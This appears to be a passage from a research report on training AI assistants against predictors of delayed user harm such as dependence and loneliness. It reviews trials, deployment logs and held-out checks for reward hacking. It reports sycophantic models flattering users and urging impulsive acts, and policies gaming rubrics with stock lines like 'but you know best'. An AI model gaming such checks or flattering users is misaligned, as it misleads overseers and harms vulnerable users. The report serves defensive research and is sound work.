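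People who had talked to the sycophantic assistant were more convinced that they were right, by about 1.0 point on a 7-point scale. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 0.49 points (0.22 to 0.75). Participants' messages to the other person in a conflict contained an apology or an admission of fault in 50% of cases after sycophantic replies, compared with 75% after the other replies.

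The "dependence" in the paper's title is weaker than dependence as defined for a harm predictor. People trusted the sycophantic assistant more and rated their likelihood of coming back to it 0.61 points higher on the same scale. The researchers measured this at the end of one session and did not check whether anyone came back. They had no neutral assistant for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement, so the figures show the difference between approval and disapproval.

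In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, a challenging one or no assistant. Those with an assistant discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. By the end, the sycophantic group was less satisfied with their real-life social contact than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale). Their preference for advice from friends and family over advice from the assistant was also 0.37 points weaker. The sycophantic group spent no less time with other people than the neutral group did.

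Ibrahim and colleagues think the assistant raised the standard by which people judged their friends. Participants felt almost as well understood by the sycophantic assistant as by the people in their lives, and a statistical analysis linked this to the fall in satisfaction. The researchers didn't randomise how understood participants felt, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the fall itself.

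This result shows a limit of the check suggested earlier for the man who talks to his assistant every night. Counting his evenings with other people would show whether he had given up his choir, but not whether he had started to find it disappointing.

Sycophancy lowered satisfaction by 0.20 standard deviations. If satisfaction follows a bell curve in both groups, a random person from the sycophantic group has about a 56% chance of being less satisfied than a random person from the neutral group. A predictor based only on the exact effect of sycophancy would therefore score just 0.56 on the scale where 0.5 is guessing. A predictor could score much higher by identifying people who were already unhappy with their friends, but that wouldn't help in choosing replies. A developer who picked the more accurate predictor could easily pick the one that is less useful for deciding how the assistant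 should behave.

When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic assistant, even though that style causes the harm here. If a developer rewards both user approval and low predicted harm, the two rewards are likely to conflict on sycophancy.

### Using the assistant less

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They randomly assigned 981 people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They detected no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes: loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use.

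Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, whatever their group. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already doing badly may have turned to the chatbot more. The trial did not assign the amount of use, so its results cannot separate these explanations. A harm predictor trained on these records would still learn that long conversations predict worse outcomes, and a policy trained against it might learn to end conversations early.

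*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a smaller, 21-day trial with 183 people. One group chatted every day with Replika, a companion app, while the other played word games. Chatting had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). With so few people, the trial could have missed small effects in either direction. Like the larger trial, it did not establish how much use is too much.

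The best evidence that using assistants less can help comes from a trial in which 625 active ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day (Kraut and Yang, 2026, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*). The longer break reduced loneliness slightly (estimated effect −0.10, p = 0.03). Two weeks after people had gone back to using AI, the effect was −0.16 (p = 0.02). The two results point in the same direction, though neither is overwhelming evidence.

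About 84% of these people said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity. During the break, some asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to the AI. A predictor that checks conversations for signs of loneliness would miss this kind of lost contact, because a request to fix a spreadsheet contains no such sign, even if the user would otherwise have spent time with a colleague.

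### Suggestions, breaks and reminders

A limited search found no trial that isolates the effect of an assistant suggesting that a user see friends, prompting them to take a break, or repeatedly reminding them that it is not human. The trials above offer only indirect evidence about each.

The closest test of reminders is another experiment by Cheng and colleagues. They asked 801 people to imagine being in a conflict and to read a reply about it. They told some that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had written the same text. People who believed that an AI had written it trusted it less, rated it lower and were less inclined to return for more advice. But the label did not detectably change how much sycophancy affected their judgement of the conflict. Luettgau and colleagues told all their participants that the advice came from a language model and that they should treat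 it with caution, but three quarters of those who discussed a problem reported following it.

A reminder might therefore reduce users' trust and their wish to return without making the assistant any less influential, and a predictor could wrongly score this as lower dependence. This is still a guess about long-term use, because reading one label before an imaginary dispute is very different from hearing every night that your companion is a machine.

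Users may also ignore a prompt to take a break. If one user in twenty responded by giving up AI for a fortnight, with the same benefit as in Kraut and Yang's trial, the average effect on loneliness would be −0.005. A blunt prompt might also upset some people. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 15.8% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. These people had chosen to say goodbye, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the result is a reason to test the tone of such prompts as well as their content.

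The effect of encouraging a user to contact friends or family probably depends largely on whether the assistant repeats a stock line every night or gives practical help and follows up. For instance, it might help a lonely man decide on Monday what to say to his sister, then ask on Thursday how the call went. A trial of the stock line would be weak evidence about the effect of that kind of help.

Luettgau and colleagues' trial tested part of this difference by instructing half of the advice-giving assistants to offer actionable advice and the other half to keep it general. The instruction had no reliable effect on whether people followed the advice or on their wellbeing. However, the assistant had only one conversation with each person, so it never asked how things had gone. People were also more likely to follow advice that surprised them. This is only a correlation, but it suggests the man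 may be less likely to follow a line he has already read forty times.

An assistant needs some memory to follow up. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, memory of earlier conversations had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. The researchers told the assistant to use what it remembered, but not to encourage people to see friends or to check whether they had. Persistent, specific encouragement may work much better than the stock line, but these trials give developers no data for training a predictor to tell the two apart.

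### From average effects to a trained policy

A developer could use such trials to catch a bad predictor by running it on the transcripts from two groups and comparing the predicted difference with the measured one. A predictor that forecast a large gain in wellbeing from Luettgau and colleagues' advice sessions would fail this test.

Passing would be weaker evidence, because researchers in these trials chose the assistants' behaviour in advance and set it with an instruction or a steering vector. None of the assistants had trained against the predictor, so they had not learned to give the replies it mistakenly scores well. Newer assistants have also replaced Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o since the trials, and they may behave differently even at the same level of warmth.

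In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the assistant was equally warm to everyone in a group. A trained policy can instead single out a few users, as one did in Williams and colleagues' simulations. Suppose a policy trained against a harm predictor raised the risk of dependence by 20 percentage points for 2% of its users. The overall rate would rise by 0.4 points. If about 18% of users become dependent, as in the worked example, a trial with 1,000 people in each group would have a margin of error of about 3.4 points and would almost certainly miss the change.

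## What records of deployed assistants show

A developer's logs hold millions of conversations, so they can reveal problems too rare to detect in a trial of a few thousand people. But a log stops when the user closes the app, and the user may never come back to say how things turned out.

### Potential harm in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, a paper by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, during one week in December 2025. A small language model discarded conversations with no apparent bearing on disempowerment, leaving about 7%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated those for three kinds of disempowerment: inaccurate beliefs about reality, value judgements that aren't the user's own, and actions that conflict with the user's values.

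A transcript seldom shows what a person's values are, so the researchers mainly rated the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls prescriptions and shapes how patients understand their own health. Every appointment therefore creates potential for disempowerment, but the patient is actually disempowered only if the doctor acts against what the patient considers to be in their interest.

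About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

The researchers also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720) and of distorted actions in 0.018% (roughly 270). In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached them on, mostly to romantic interests, relatives and former partners. Many immediately regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own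 intuition".

A rating of potential harm can overstate or understate the actual harm. Someone who asks for the exact wording of a difficult message may send it and be glad they did, while a user who was harmed may not realise it or may never return to say so. Most of the users who had adopted false beliefs still held them at the end of the conversation and expressed no regret. A harm predictor trained on expressed regret would therefore learn to treat many of those conversations as harmless.

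For these reasons, the researchers consider their figures for actual disempowerment a probable lower bound. But because the events are so rare, classifier errors could instead make the figures too high. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 10,000, false alarms would make up more than half of the 0.018%. The researchers argue that frequent false alarms would have shown up when they scanned a larger set of conversations, but they validated these classifiers on only a handful of real cases.

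### Do classifiers match what users report?

A developer can check a classifier by asking users. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab built 25 classifiers of emotional cues. Some detect signs of loneliness or dependence across a whole conversation, while others detect something specific, such as a user expressing affection or the assistant calling someone "sweetie".

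The researchers compared the classifier results with pop-up survey answers from about 400 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. People who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations that triggered the general classifiers and the classifiers for affection and for seeking support. This comparison used group averages, so it doesn't show how well the classifiers identify individual users. Considering ChatGPT a friend also differs from depending on it, and the survey asked about current feelings, so the match doesn't show whether the classifiers can predict later harm.

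The match was less consistent in the same researchers' four-week trial. People who began the trial lonelier showed more emotional cues, but people who began it more dependent did not. The heaviest users, who ended the trial more dependent, triggered the classifiers more often, but conversation length may explain part of this. A conversation counts as positive if any message in it triggers the classifier, so long conversations have more chances to trigger it.

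The trial also showed that an assistant's manner can change the score without a matching change in users. The researchers instructed one voice to be engaging and another to be neutral. The engaging voice triggered the classifiers of assistant messages more often, but the classifiers of user messages showed no such pattern. If a harm predictor is based on the assistant's messages, the policy can lower the score by dropping pet names, even if a lonely user keeps talking late into the night.

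Averages over all users can hide large differences between them. Most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users whose conversations the researchers analysed almost never triggered most of the classifiers. But a small number in the top tenth could trigger a classifier in more than half of their conversations.

### Approval and the phrase "you know best"

Claude users can rate a reply with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. *Who's in Charge?* classified more than 500,000 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, and 79.8% of the ratings were positive. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of disempowerment received positive ratings more often than average, as did conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs. The share of positive ratings was well below average when users had acted against their own values, presumably because many of them already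 regretted it.

Timing may explain some of the higher approval of flagged conversations. The share of positive ratings rose from about 76% to 84% over the period while flagged conversations became more common, so a disproportionate number of them came from months when ratings were higher overall. This could account for up to about four percentage points of the difference. The ratings also don't show whether the same users would have preferred a different reply.

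The researchers then tested whether a preference model, a reward model trained on human preferences, discourages disempowering replies. They had a language model write 3,600 conversations and kept the 360 most likely to lead to such a reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus 4.5 graded whether each reply supported disempowerment. Next, the researchers applied best-of-n sampling with a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

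Choosing the preference model's top-scoring reply from a larger set of candidates hardly changed how often that reply was disempowering. The preference model therefore didn't reliably give disempowering replies lower scores, but it was also less favourable to them than the thumbs-up ratings might suggest. The researchers had selected the prompts to provoke bad replies, so the test doesn't show how common such replies are in ordinary use.

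In one of the published examples, a tired user has a report due at five, hasn't eaten, and asks Claude to "just decide for me". Both replies tell the user to eat and then go back to the report. The first phrases this as orders and scores 0.84. The second adds that the user knows their own body and work situation better, asks what sounds doable, and scores −0.14. The grader classed only the first as disempowering, but it is unclear which reply would have been better for the user.

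The researchers found that their grader sometimes rated replies with identical advice differently only because one added something like "but you know best". They mention this as a source of noise, which is reasonable when measuring a preference model, but it would be a bigger problem in training. They call for preference models that include empowerment as a training signal, but a policy trained against this grader could learn to keep giving the same orders and add "but you know best".

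The main Claude model of late 2025 already produced this kind of wording. In three of the four published examples, the reply that the grader preferred says, after "That said", that the user knows themselves, their child or their situation best. Four examples chosen by the researchers can't show how common the formula is, or whether training on a similar grader produced it. A count across unrelated conversations would be better evidence, because the wording can be sensible in each conversation even if the model uses it automatically.

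### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that reached ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI had added users' ratings to the reward for the model. The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As an invented example, suppose a flattering reply loses 0.2 points on the primary reward and gains 0.5 on predicted approval. If approval has a weight of 0.3, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.05. If the weight is 0.5, flattery raises the total by 0.05, so training starts to favour it.

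In this early assessment, OpenAI names the ratings as one likely contributor among several. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's community forum, quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The tests before release did not stop the update. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared conversations, generally looked good, but none of the ones used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. A small group of users tried the new model in a live comparison and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response.

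The users' response was weak evidence of quality, because people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments also trusted a sycophantic assistant more, and the version with the most visible hacking got the most hearts in Meta's live test of predicted hearts.

OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of the full release and began restoring the old model on 28 April. It has since promised to block releases over concerns about behaviour, even when live comparisons look good. But the quick discovery is only partly reassuring about slower harms. Two days were enough to notice flattery because it is visible in the replies, but if a new assistant made people lonelier over two months, its replies might look fine throughout.

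### Tests that score supportive replies

OpenAI later added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the guides used in these tests, which set out how the assistant should and shouldn't reply to a user who seems attached to it at the expense of other relationships. OpenAI uses the guides both to train the model and to test it, so a high score partly shows that the model has learned the guides.

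In an addendum to GPT-5's system card, a document about the model's safety testing, OpenAI describes a test of whether replies avoid content that its policies on unhealthy dependence disallow. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations, automated graders found that 97.6% of the updated model's replies complied, compared with 50.7% for the version from August 2025. The failure rate therefore fell by about 95%.

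Clinicians who judged 507 replies saw a smaller improvement, with 42% fewer undesirable replies than from GPT-4o. The automated graders' percentage has a different baseline, so the two aren't directly comparable. Of the three areas OpenAI tested, self-harm had the smallest proportional drop in failures according to the automated graders but the largest according to clinicians. Differences between the older models could explain this, or the graders may reward features that matter less to clinicians. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

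OpenAI also estimates that the update cut non-compliant replies about emotional reliance by roughly 80% in actual use. About 0.15% of weekly users show possible signs of heightened attachment. Both figures come from conversations, and OpenAI does not report how these users fared later.

In one of OpenAI's sample replies, the assistant tells a user who prefers talking to AIs over real people that it is there to add to what people give the user, and that "you deserve connection with others too". It then asks what makes talking to it feel easier. The reply would get the same score whether that question helped a lonely man work out why he avoids ringing his sister or just kept him talking to the assistant for another half an hour.

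None of these documents reports that a developer trained an assistant on a predictor of delayed harm. In its account of the April update, OpenAI lists reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, following its own behaviour guidelines, safety and whether users like the reply, but the list is open-ended, so there may be others. The guides on emotional reliance are closer to such a predictor, but they are used to judge the reply itself, not to forecast what happens to the user. *Who's in Charge?* suggests using long-term outcomes in preference learning in future work.

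OpenAI has since introduced a benchmark that gives a more explicit role to encouraging users to seek help from other people. The company consulted more than 80 licensed experts on it, according to Digital Trends in October 2026. The benchmark tests whether a chatbot asks suitable questions, notices when a situation is urgent and suggests such help if the user needs it. It also covers everyday conversations about stress and relationships, where the value of encouraging users to turn to others is less certain than in an emergency.

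According to the same report, OpenAI's newer models followed the company's safety policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. The report does not present these figures as scores on the new benchmark.

Independent testing also found that models' replies have improved. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, published an evaluation of 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. It generated more than 50,000 conversations between these models and 157 simulated users, many with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Automated judges scored each conversation for 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of these behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the rest are more exploratory.

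The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Newer models also helped users connect with human support significantly more often, though some still helped with creative writing that seemed to be about the user's own suicide. Transluce could test the older models only through their developers' APIs, so people who used them in consumer apps may have had a different experience.

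OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how people use their assistants for mental health support, and Transluce used it to make the simulated users more realistic. This should make the measurements of the models' replies more relevant to actual use. But simulated users can't show what a real person does after reading a reply, such as whether they call someone.

### Whether users take the advice

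An assistant should urge a suicidal user to contact a crisis line or someone they trust, even if the user may refuse. A developer can reasonably treat that reply as a goal in itself and measure how often it appears. But suggesting that the lonely man call a friend is useful mainly if he calls one, or at least thinks about it.

The share of users who act on a suggestion is

P(assistant makes it) × P(user acts on it, given that the assistant makes it).

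A count of encouraging replies estimates only the first factor. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an assistant encourages 40% of lonely users to contact someone and 10% of those users do. After training, it encourages 80%, but the advice is now so routine that only 5% act on it. In both cases, 4% of lonely users follow the advice, although the score for encouragement has doubled. The product of the two factors also doesn't measure whether the contact made anyone less lonely.

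*Who's in Charge?* describes users who rejected this kind of advice. In one group with severe reliance on Claude, people in suicidal crises repeatedly refused to contact crisis services or anyone they knew, and some angrily told the assistant to "stop suggesting it". In a group with milder reliance, users kept asking for reassurance about their health or relationships. Claude often pointed this out, and many agreed, promised to stop and then asked again.

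These cases show that a correct and explicit reply can fail to change what someone does, but they can't show how often. The researchers found them by looking for severe or moderate reliance, so users who took the advice early would be less likely to appear. It may also be impossible to tell a user who left to call a friend from one who gave up on the conversation, because the messages stop in both cases.

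## Held-out predictors and other checks during training

A developer can use a held-out predictor to look for gaming before any results from real users arrive. The held-out predictor is a second harm predictor that is kept out of training and used only to test the assistant.

### Setting up a held-out predictor

A developer with outcome records can set up the check in five steps.

1. Split the records by user, so that each person's conversations go to only one predictor, and by period, so that the predictors learn from different months. Otherwise both can pick up the same people's habits or the same passing trends.
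2. Train the predictor that will supply the reward on one part of the records. Train the held-out predictor on the other part, starting from a different family of language model and, if possible, adding information that the training predictor lacks.
3. Compare both predictors' forecasts with known outcomes for the original assistant, and note any difference between their averages.
4. Train the assistant against the training predictor alone. Do not use held-out scores to adjust the reward or to choose a checkpoint, which is a version of the model saved partway through training.
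5. At fixed intervals, have the current assistant reply in a reserved set of conversations, score the replies with both predictors, and record how the gap changes.

In the worked example, the suggestion to see friends has no effect, and training leads the assistant to make it to every user. Suppose the held-out predictor also reads users' earlier conversations, and in five cases out of eight those conversations show whether the user has friends. In those five cases it correctly ignores the suggestion, and its forecasts still average 18% after training. In the other three it relies on the suggestion, as the training predictor does, and forecasts 10%. Its overall average is 5/8 × 18% + 3/8 × 10% = 15%.

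| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Training predictor | 18% | 10% |
| Held-out predictor | 18% | 15% |
| Actual dependence | 18% | 18% |

The new five-point gap reveals the gaming but understates the false improvement, which is eight points. A developer who trusted the held-out figure would report that dependence fell by three points when it had not fallen.

The gap appears only because the held-out predictor has extra information. If it read only the latest conversation, it would learn the same rates of 10% and 20% from its own records and also forecast 10% after training, so there would be no gap. This would be true even if it came from a different model family and learned from other users and months.

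### Reading the gap

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tracked the gap between two judges' scores while training an 8-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions. The first judge, a cheap language model, graded the answers against a rubric and supplied the reward. Every 20 steps, a stronger model from another company, which cost 20 times as much, also graded answers to a separate benchmark. On this benchmark, the cheap judge's scores climbed to 72%, while the stronger judge's scores peaked at about 31% around step 240 and then declined. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points.

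Yang and colleagues look at whether the two judges' scores diverge during training. They draw no conclusions from the size of the gap, since one judge may just be stricter than the other, but a fixed difference in strictness cannot explain a gap that grows. They acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might change as the policy changes.

*SeekJudge* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer, shows why the starting gap between a reward model and an independent check matters. With one reward model, the agents' pass rate rose by 30.1 points under that model but by only 5.1 under an independent, rule-based check. With another, the reward model's pass rate was 16.9 points below the rule-based rate at the start and 13.9 points below it at the end. The rule-based check therefore didn't confirm about three points of the reported improvement, even though the reward model's pass rate was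 never the higher of the two.

The independent check can also be incomplete. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking by coding agents, found held-out tests useful but "not foolproof". Some agents cheated and still failed the visible tests, and some failures on held-out tests may have reflected gaps in the tests.

### Errors that predictors share

Using several judges from different companies helps catch some errors. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, checked their training judges against a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. At each checkpoint, they measured the share of rubric criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. With a weak training judge on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, it stayed between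 15% and 21%.

But the panel used the same rubric as the training judge. With that rubric, its three models chose the answer from the model trained with the stronger judge over the original model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they chose the original model's answer on 78.4%. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

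About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded responses for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Mahmoud and colleagues note that boilerplate disclaimers can satisfy some of these criteria. In a rubric for loneliness, a response could likewise satisfy "encourages human contact" by saying "maybe call a friend", and three judges from three companies might all give it credit.

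Predictors built on different model families are also less independent than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Choosing the best available model for each predictor may therefore make the predictors' mistakes more alike.

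*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. In the worked example, the predictors estimate dependence at 10% and 15%. If actual dependence is 18%, their errors are −8 and −3 percentage points. If it is 15%, their errors are −5 and 0. The estimates and the gap between them are the same in both cases, so the developer needs outside evidence, which the paper calls an anchor, to tell them apart.

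With only one noisy anchor, a developer cannot tell the anchor's error from an error shared by every predictor. Two anchors with independent errors let the developer distinguish them. Afrin and Shihab consider such independence most credible when the anchors work differently, as an exact check and a held-out judge do. To measure a user's dependence on the assistant, the developer could use a follow-up questionnaire and a record of how the user spent the week as anchors. Testing with unfamiliar simulated users has the same weakness as testing with more judges. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, the simulated users registered an improvement that people did not detect.

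### When checking becomes training

If a developer trains sixteen versions of the assistant and releases the one with the lowest forecast of delayed harm from the held-out predictor, that predictor's score no longer provides an independent check. The predictor never supplied a reward, but the developer used its forecasts to select the assistant's behaviour.

Part of the problem is luck. If all sixteen versions are equally good and each average forecast has an independent random error of one percentage point, the lowest forecast will be about 1.8 points too low on average. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured this effect in language models that rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite whenever it scored better on a fixed set of questions. The final score was higher than accuracy on held-out questions by 13 to 20 points when the fixed set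 had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 questions never used for selection removed the average bias in the reported gain. But individual estimates were still off by about six points, more than the five-point gap in the worked example. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reducing it to one point would take roughly 2,300 questions.

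Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how to limit the problem by revealing less about the held-out data. Their Thresholdout algorithm compares a result on the training data with the same result on the held-out data. If the two are close, it reports only that they are close. Otherwise it returns the held-out result with random noise added. The paper also proves that if an analyst's choices depend on k yes-or-no answers from the data, the chance that the next check misleads is at most 2^k times what it would be for a check planned in advance. After five such answers, a risk of one in 10,000 becomes at most 32 in 10,000. The guarantee weakens faster with exact scores, which reveal much more than yes-or-no answers.

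These methods deal with chance patterns in a particular set of conversations, but they don't correct a held-out predictor that has learned to give credit for useless advice. If one of the sixteen versions gives that advice more often, it will score well on fresh conversations too. A developer should therefore also limit how often the predictor itself influences decisions. A sensible routine is to fix the dates of a few checks in advance, report only pass or fail to the team training the assistant, and keep another predictor unused until just before release. If a failed check leads the team to change the reward, they should treat that predictor as part of training from then on.

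### Stopping early

Developers can also use a held-out score to decide when to stop training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with weak judges, the training score rose until the end or close to it, while the panel's score peaked partway through. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A developer who stops at such a peak has used the held-out score to choose a checkpoint, so they need a different predictor for the final check.

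Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that requires no outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in context, then measured the probability the policy assigned to those answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. It measures how thoroughly the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it wouldn't detect that the rubric rewards useless advice.

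Neither signal would stop training in the worked example. The held-out forecast falls steadily from 18% to 15% as the suggestion spreads.

### Testing a single cue

A cue test can show which wording caused a gap between two predictors, since the gap alone does not. The developer adds "maybe call a friend" to one reply in a conversation, changes nothing else and compares the forecasts before and after. In the worked example, the added phrase lowers the training predictor's forecast of delayed harm from 20% to 10%, but a randomised experiment would find that it has no benefit.

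The same test reveals the held-out predictor's error. Its forecast stays the same in the five of eight cases where it has information on whether the user has friends and drops by ten points in the other three, an average drop of 3.75 points. A cue test can find an error that both predictors share because the randomised experiment provides the correct answer.

Removing the line from replies that already contain it should give the same result in reverse. Rewording it as "is there anyone you could ring this week?" helps show whether the predictor responds to the advice or to a particular phrase. Putting it in the reply about boiling an egg shows whether the predictor accounts for context.

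Developers can similarly test the trained assistant by changing one fact about the user. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues did this in *MONA* (2025) with a model that decided on loan applications. They changed only the applicant's nationality. The model's performance fell sharply, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality even though its written summaries never mentioned it.

Developers can also test the monitoring itself by planting a cue. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a testbed that injects known biases into a judge to study how they trigger reward hacking. A developer could make a copy of the harm predictor that gives better scores to replies that mention the weather, train a small assistant against it, and check whether the held-out predictor detects the problem. A held-out predictor that catches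 this cue might still miss subtler ones.

### When nobody knows what the cue does

For most wording, the developer has no randomised trial result to compare with the predictor's response. The developer can use common sense for some tests, since nobody expects a line about friends in an egg recipe to prevent dependence. But to find out how the suggestion affects the lonely man, the developer would have to run a trial.

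The trial can be fairly small if the predicted effect is large. A trial needs about 200 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 10% by the usual statistical standard. Detecting a fall from 18% to 17% would take about 23,000 in each. A trial with a few hundred users could therefore show that a predicted ten-point benefit is far too large, but not whether the suggestion helps a little. The developer still has to wait a month, but only once for each important cue instead of before every update.

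In the meantime, the developer can delete suggestions to see friends from replies before the predictor scores them. Training then no longer directly rewards the stock line, but it also stops rewarding useful versions of the advice, such as helping the man decide what to say to his sister. The developer could instead limit how far any one sentence can lower the forecast, which is less drastic but leaves some reward for gaming.

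### Ensembles and changing rubrics

Another common defence is to train against an ensemble, a group of reward models whose scores the developer combines. If J models have errors of equal variance σ² and an average correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

If the models' errors each have variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ = 0.6, averaging five models reduces the variance to 0.68σ², and averaging a hundred reduces it only to about 0.60σ². If ten harm predictors learn from the same misleading records, all ten may forecast 10%, and their average will be 10%. Using the most pessimistic forecast would not help either, because it would also be 10%.

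Afrin and Shihab, citing Coste and colleagues, report that early experiments found ensembles often reduce over-optimisation. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that reward models that differed from the start of pretraining made a better ensemble than those that differed only in their final training. Both kinds of ensemble did better than a single reward model, but some reward hacking persisted because every member made similar mistakes. *UMM-RM* (2025) notes that ensembles tend to take more resources to train or run.

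*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result for a model trained on maths problems with rewards from several evaluators. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, but late in training it still rose while the model's accuracy fell.

Yang and colleagues used fewer resources to vary the reward, removing a random share of the rubric's criteria at each training step so that a trick that satisfied one criterion would not earn a reward every time. On science questions, training with the full rubric led the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model to fall 21.5 points from its peak, compared with 16.4 points when they dropped about half of the criteria. On medical questions, the score late in training was 30.1% with half of the criteria dropped and 28.2% with the full rubric. The method reduced the damage but did not eliminate it, and each condition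 had only one run.

Overlapping criteria weaken this defence. If three criteria all reward mentioning friends and the developer drops each with probability one half, all three disappear only one time in eight. Dropping them as a group removes the reward half the time, and this worked better in Yang and colleagues' experiments. But if every criterion in the rubric rests on the same false belief about what helps lonely people, the criteria that remain after random removal still reflect that belief.

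### Correcting the predictor

A developer can also train the predictor to resist particular cues. In adversarial training, the developer looks for replies that fool the predictor and adds them to its training data with the right labels. In causal training, the developer uses pairs of conversations that differ in one feature, with labels that reflect the feature's actual effect. In the worked example, the developer would add or remove the suggestion in thousands of old conversations and give both versions the same risk label, so that the predictor learned to ignore the suggestion.

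These methods work best when the right label is obvious, as it was when Zhao and colleagues taught their judge to reject empty answers. Yang and colleagues describe a similar approach, in which developers add criteria that penalise known failures. They point out that somebody has to write these criteria. Labels for advice to a lonely person would have to come from a trial. Even with correct labels, the assistant could switch to other untested advice, such as joining a club.

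Refitting updates the predictor with outcomes from the new assistant's users. In the worked example, adding these outcomes to the old records doesn't correct the predictor. Suppose the developer follows 10,000 users of the new assistant, all of whom receive the suggestion, and 1,800 become dependent. Combined with the 10,000 old records, this gives 12,000 users who received the suggestion, of whom 2,000 (16.7%) became dependent, compared with 20% of the 8,000 who didn't receive it. The refitted predictor would still predict 3.3 percentage points less dependence with the suggestion. Using only the new records wouldn't help, because everyone in them received the suggestion. To measure its effect, the developer needs to withhold it from some users at random.

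Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, train a policy on a flawed reward, collect preferences between its behaviour and that of a reference policy, and use them to learn a correction to the reward. They then train again with the corrected reward and repeat the process. Where the original reward ranked two outcomes wrongly, the method tends to lower the score of the worse one instead of raising the score of the better one.

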